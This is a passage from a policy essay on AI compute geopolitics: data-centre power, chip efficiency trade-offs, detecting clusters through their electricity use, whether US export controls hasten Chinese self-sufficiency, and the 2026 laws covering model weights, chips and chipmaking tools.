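SemiAnalysis expects construction to continue despite the shortage, with companies generating their own power on site ("behind the meter") instead of relying on the utility. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such sites. A power plant for a 1 GW data centre costs about $5 billion, and they estimate that selling a leading model's output can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt each year. If revenue were a tenth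 of that, at the same 90% margin, the plant would still pay for itself in about seven months.

This brings SemiAnalysis close to Epoch AI's position, and the main uncertainty left is the speed of delivery. Only about 3 GW of on-site power will be running American data centres by the end of 2026. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that permits and pipelines have already delayed some large projects, and that the agency's satellite tracking found many still at an early stage. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that if demand is high, existing gas and coal plants will run more until 2030, because few new ones can open in time. Power therefore seems likely to delay American data centres and raise their costs without firmly limiting how many get built.

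Those who can withhold electricity from American AI companies are mostly American utilities, state regulators and neighbours who object. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends faster permits, faster grid connections and better use of existing power lines, all of which the United States could adopt without another country's consent.

### Trading power for chips

A data centre's computing speed depends on both its power supply and the efficiency of its chips:

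operations per second = power × share that reaches the chips × operations per joule

A country with inefficient chips can match the speed of efficient ones by using more chips and more power. A company can also trade speed for lower power use on a single chip. A circuit's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and slower circuits can work at lower voltage. A chip that runs 20% slower on 10% less voltage does 80% of the work with about 65% of the power. A company might slow its chips down if it has many of them and little electricity, but it would run them at full speed if it had only a few.

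Suppose China wants a cluster equal to a 1 GW American site filled with Nvidia B300s. At 8-bit precision, the B300 does about 3.1 times as much work per watt as Huawei's Ascend 950PR card, and at 4-bit precision about 4.6 times. The efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a factor of 3.1 is equivalent to a lag of a little over three years. A chip two years behind would need about twice the power. If cooling and other equipment grow in proportion, the extra power comes to this:

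| Power needed for the same work | Cluster's total | Extra power | Extra as share of capacity China expects to add in 2026 | Extra as share of thermal capacity added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 GW | 1 GW | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 3.1 times | 3.1 GW | 2.1 GW | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 4.6 times | 4.6 GW | 3.6 GW | 0.9% | 4.2% |

In the middle case, the extra electricity would be about 18 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of the 10,368 terawatt-hours that China used in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost about $1.3 billion a year, which is a real handicap for a business but a small one for a state.

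Finding the chips would be much harder. Epoch AI estimates that processors use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so the American site would hold around 360,000 B300s, equivalent to about 820,000 H100s. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would just about match that. China has enough power for many more AI chips than it can make.

The inefficiency would matter more if China could make far more chips. In 2025 Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Matching that sector's computing power with chips that need 3.1 times the electricity would take 155 GW. Running constantly, those chips would use about 13% as much electricity as China did in 2025, or more than two years of growth in its consumption.

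### Turbines and transformers

Some parts of a power system do come from few suppliers. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric are among the main makers of the large transformers that connect power stations and data centres to high-voltage lines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that buyers now wait three to four years for turbines and the transformers that power stations need, up from about 18 months.

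This shortage affects the United States more than China. American data centre developers want gas plants because they can run at any hour, and turbine supply still limits planned projects, according to *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026). China relies mainly on coal, wind, solar and hydropower, makes most of the equipment for them itself, and has a large transformer industry. Refusing to sell it gas turbines would do little to slow its data centres. China could do more harm to the United States by withholding batteries, because it makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells and American developers planned to add 24 GW of battery storage in 2026.

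American buyers have also found substitutes for large turbines. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. Many of them make piston engines or fuel cells. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Large turbines are scarce, but withholding them gives little control over a buyer who can order engines instead. Transformers are harder to avoid, because even a site with its own generators has to change the voltage.

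Countries with spare energy can use it to bargain. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and its 2025 agreement with the United States would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. The UAE can offer power faster than many American utilities, but the US government decides whether it gets the chips.

### Finding data centres by their power

Electricity is more useful to governments as evidence. A company planning a gigawatt site has to sign a contract with a utility or buy generators, and both usually leave records. In most of the United States, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a full air-quality review with at least 30 days for public comment. In March 2026 Mississippi approved a 41-turbine, 1.2 GW plant to power xAI's Colossus 2, so anyone could learn roughly how large the data centre would be.

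Satellite images can reveal data centres whose owners publish nothing about them. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate its power use from the cooling equipment on its roof and grounds. Ostrovsky marks this equipment on a satellite image of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. Construction is also visible, often a year or more before the chips arrive, which gives a government time to ask questions.

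Inefficient chips make a large cluster harder to hide. CSIS suggested that China might disguise one as an aluminium smelter. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year, at about 14 MWh per tonne, draws roughly 0.8 GW. That demand could conceal a large data centre, but not one drawing the 3.1 GW that Chinese chips would need to match a 1 GW American site.

A developer could split a training run between sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run might use a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each of those dozen sites would draw over 800 megawatts. A 1-gigawatt run split between 20 sites would draw only 50 megawatts at each, which is much easier to overlook.

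Power use is also weak evidence of what the chips are doing. A site may be training a model, serving customers or running ordinary websites. Demand at AI data centres swings unusually widely and rapidly, which a utility might notice on its meters, but the batteries that operators install to steady the supply will also smooth out the swings. Public records help less in a country that wants to keep a site secret. They can have gaps even in the United States, where Mississippi let xAI run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit.

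The most serious limit is that an important training run may not need much power. About 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. At 700 watts each, with processors using 40% of the site's power, they would need about 50 megawatts, half the 100-megawatt threshold for the list of large data centres that Sastry and colleagues cited. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a run that needs 50 megawatts today will need about 8 next year, and an inspector looking at power bills would have to rule out thousands of ordinary factories.

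## Whether controls hasten replacement, and what the law protects

China generates its own electricity, so no other country can pressure it by withholding electricity. Critics of export controls expect China to become self-sufficient in chips too, and think the controls are speeding this up. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, wrote, "Rather than slowing China's ascent, the U.S. government is hastening it." Some supporters of controls partly agree. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology, which would weaken any attempt to govern AI through compute.

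### How denial could create a competitor

A Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try a domestic one, which will probably break down more often and spoil more wafers. So the domestic toolmaker never gets the months of factory use that would reveal its machine's faults. An export ban guarantees the toolmaker customers, who have to keep working with it until the machine runs properly. The ban also gives the state a reason to cover the losses, and chip designers, factories and toolmakers a common goal.

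*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) models how export controls can hasten a supplier's replacement, based on Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking materials for South Korea. One supplier dominates the market, but weaker companies could enter if a customer paid to improve their products. Suppose a chipmaker earns 5 a year with the dominant supplier and would earn 6 with a newcomer, but upgrading the newcomer costs 30. An extra 1 a year does not justify the expense. After a ban, the chipmaker earns nothing unless it switches, so the upgrade brings in 6 a year and pays for itself in five years. If the ban then ends, the chipmaker has already spent the 30, so the old supplier has to cut its price to win the customer back.

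In the model, a cut-off customer pays for a new supplier when

yearly profit ÷ (1 − β) > cost of upgrading the supplier + cost of adapting the customer's own factory

where β is the weight the customer gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. At β = 0.9, the customer will spend up to ten years' profit. State subsidies reduce the cost, and guaranteed demand makes the profit more certain.

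Park's model assumes the upgrade works immediately, which is reasonable for some materials but not for lithography. If the new machine takes ten years to develop, the customer will spend only about 3.5 years' profit on it (10 × 0.9^10), so a private company would probably not pay for it. The result also requires companies already good enough to be worth upgrading. The model therefore suggests controls will backfire most where several firms are nearly as good as the leader, unless almost all of them join the ban.

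Ansari describes a 2026 game-theoretic model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues in which weak controls let a rival keep evading them, while very strict ones speed up the rival's own innovation. In the model, the most effective controls combine calibrated enforcement with costs that the regulated companies can manage. This is a reason to avoid very strict controls only if evasion and replacement are alternatives, so that blocking one sends more money to the other. But China has done both at once, with Huawei stockpiling millions of dies from TSMC while SMIC expanded its own production.

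### What the record shows

The best evidence comes from a 2007 rule that restricted US exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

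| Change relative to the comparison group | |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55% |
| Research and development spending | +49% |
| Patent applications | +41% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65% |
| Related patent applications by the firms' Chinese suppliers | +361% |

The suppliers' figure probably starts from a low base, since the share of them applying for any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. But the overall pattern is good evidence that controls made Chinese firms try harder. It is less clear whether they succeeded, because a patent doesn't show that a product works. The firms also went without more than half of the goods they used to import, which was the rule's purpose.

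When China cut its rare earth export quotas in 2010, companies around the world developed other supplies and new technology, according to research that Liu and colleagues mention. Yet in 2025, after fifteen years of efforts to replace Chinese rare earths, China could still trade an easing of its rare earth limits for the end of American restrictions on chip design software.

Evidence from the current controls is harder to interpret. SMIC had record quarterly revenue of $3 billion in 2026, but contract chipmakers as a group also had record revenue, and SMIC makes many older chips that the controls do not cover. Chinese toolmakers have won a large share of their home market in etching and deposition. Tom's Hardware reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in these tools, but this is weak evidence of their progress because KLA mainly makes inspection machines.

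China was also trying to replace foreign technology long before October 2022. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The fund's faster growth after 2019 fits the critics' argument but hardly proves it. In some parts of the chip market, Chinese capacity grew more than four times as fast as world demand between 2015 and 2023, according to Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences*. Most of that period came before the 2022 controls.

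Lithography is the hardest case for the critics to explain. China's spending has achieved less there than anywhere else, even though China has never been able to buy EUV machines. If denial were enough to create a competitor, China should have made the most progress in replacing them. Park's model can explain this, because no Chinese company was close enough to ASML to be worth upgrading. A simpler possible explanation is that lithography is very hard and controls make little difference to how fast anyone learns it. ITIF also seems to recognize that lithography is different, since it praises the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

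Huawei is a real competitor in finished AI chips, but the controls still leave China with less compute for now. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would have given China about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, or 2.6 times Huawei's entire production. The strongest version of the critics' argument, that the controls leave China with more computing power, is therefore wrong in 2026, though it could become true in the 2030s.

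### A comparison that would settle more

Researchers could estimate how much the 2022 controls hastened replacement by repeating the method that Liu and colleagues used for 2007. They would pair each controlled tool with a similar one that stayed legal, such as an etching machine for advanced chips with one for older chips, and track Chinese suppliers' share of purchases of both from about 2017. If that share grew faster for the controlled tools after October 2022, but not before, the controls were probably responsible. The share of wafers that pass through domestic machines would be an even better measure, because a factory can buy a machine to satisfy officials and then leave it idle.

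The legal tools would not be a perfect comparison group. Chinese buyers expected more bans, so they had reason to replace those tools too. American suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, as part of the broad separation of supply chains that *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) documented. Both behaviors would make the effect of the controls look smaller than it was. The comparison would also have to end in 2025, because late that year China introduced a quota for domestic equipment that applies whether or not the foreign version is legal.

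No such test is possible for EUV, since China can't still buy a similar machine. But controls could still be worthwhile even if they hasten replacement. Suppose they lead China to build its own EUV machines by 2037 instead of 2042. China would go without EUV for the next decade, when it could otherwise have bought the machines from ASML, and the United States would lose the ability to withhold them from 2037 to 2042. Anyone who thinks the next decade of AI matters most would accept that exchange.

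### How each kind of lever fails

A control on a file can fail overnight, often permanently and without being noticed. A lead in machines or factories usually shrinks over years, and outsiders can follow the change through customs records, product launches and teardowns. Barnett rates the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, but losing the ability to track AI chips as only "difficult" to reverse.

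Slow failures are not always public. The Shenzhen EUV prototype existed for most of a year before Reuters reported it. Slow failures also give the rival time to prepare. The press reported the coming HBM restrictions six months before they took effect in December 2024, according to Rhodium Group, and Huawei used the time to stockpile the chips.

A government may need just as long to respond. Ansari estimates that until sometime between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for governments to require monitoring hardware inside new AI chips. Developing that hardware would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which might be too late.

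Companies lose tacit know-how one engineer at a time. An employer knows when an engineer leaves but may not learn where they went, especially if the new employer issues identity cards in false names. Each engineer knows only part of a process and needs machines and colleagues to apply it, so a rival gains from recruitment gradually. But engineers who leave keep what they know, and the Taiwanese court order against Liang Mong-song did not stop Samsung from making 14 nm chips.

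### What the law covers in December 2026

The 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was the main American attempt to license exports of model weights. The Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect and did not replace it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Commerce Department kept its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and in June 2026 it used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. Customers abroad regained access to the other model on 1 July.

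An export licence controls whom a company may give its model to. It does not make the model harder to steal, because spies would take it without a licence.

Few laws require AI companies to guard against theft. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a security level like those on RAND's scale, so companies still largely choose their own. In August 2026, two US senators introduced four bills that aim, among other things, to protect American technology from foreign espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

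Trade-secret law mostly acts after a theft. A court sentenced Linwei Ding more than four years after he began copying Google's files. The company that lost ASML's $845 million case went bankrupt, but an affiliate still operates in Beijing. The threat of prison or a lawsuit probably deters engineers who want to keep working in the United States, Taiwan or South Korea, but it means much less to a foreign intelligence officer.

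The law protects chipmaking machines better. The Netherlands and Japan require licences to export advanced tools, and by early 2025 their rules also covered spare parts and upgrades, though not servicing. The United States had already gone further in October 2022 by forcing Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced factories. Toolmakers from other countries had to withdraw only staff with American passports, so those factories kept much of the expert help they needed.

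Congress is considering three bills that would tighten controls on hardware. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators have softened the ban on servicing, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.
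- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the 2018 export law to remote use of controlled technology. It is not one of the three bills, though the AI Overwatch Act partly overlaps with it.

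None of these bills had become law by 8 December. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that legislators began trying in July to attach the three hardware bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing called the hardware bills a threat to global supply chains. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the bills needed. But five days later, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be postponed to the following year.

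The Dutch government is lobbying hard against the MATCH Act. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands has a commercial interest in opposing the bill as well as an objection of principle. The government is still willing to cooperate with Washington, and in June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, the same week it was lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

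The dispute is a risk for American policy because the control on EUV machines has been the most durable one, and it depends on Dutch export licensing. A law that stopped ASML's remaining sales of older machines but made the Netherlands less willing to cooperate on newer ones could easily do more harm than good.

### Levers with the wrong kind of protection

| Lever | How control is lost | Main legal protection | What it misses |
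|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | At once, often unseen, for good | Export licences, prosecution | The theft itself |
| Training methods | Within months, through papers, staff and model outputs | Trade-secret law, terms of use | Most legal routes, and users abroad |
| Skilled staff | One person at a time | Contracts, trade-secret law | Retired staff who move abroad |
| Chipmaking machines | Over years, mostly in view | Export licences | Some servicing by foreign staff |
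| Finished chips | Shipment by shipment | Export licences | Where chips go after sale |
| Rented chips | When a tenant takes a finished model home | Licences for exports to data centres | Tenants who hide who they are |

The law is worst matched to what it protects in the case of model weights. Governments have treated weights as goods to license or secrets whose theft is punished afterward, but control over them can be lost within hours, so they need protection beforehand. A better law would require physical limits on outgoing data and inspections by outsiders, and would penalize weak security even if nothing had been stolen. It would have to start early, since much of the necessary hardware takes years to build.

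No legal instrument protects training methods well. A government could restrict researchers' publications and job moves, but that would slow its own companies, and competitors would still learn a good deal from the finished models. The government would probably do better to accept that methods leak within months and set its other controls accordingly.

Export law deals mainly with goods that cross a border, while renting out chips is a service, so even the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres works only if officials know who the tenants are. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering, and to count each customer's chip-hours. The counts would reveal a large training run without anyone reading the customer's data or code. A customer could split the run between several providers, so the providers would have to share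 their counts.

The law protects machines much better than it protects the know-how of the people who understand them. The retired ASML engineers in Shenzhen could be useful without shipping anything. ASML or the Dutch government could pay retired specialists not to work for Chinese programmes. Matching the $700,000 signing bonuses that some of these programmes have offered would cost $70 million for 100 people, less than half the price of one EUV machine.
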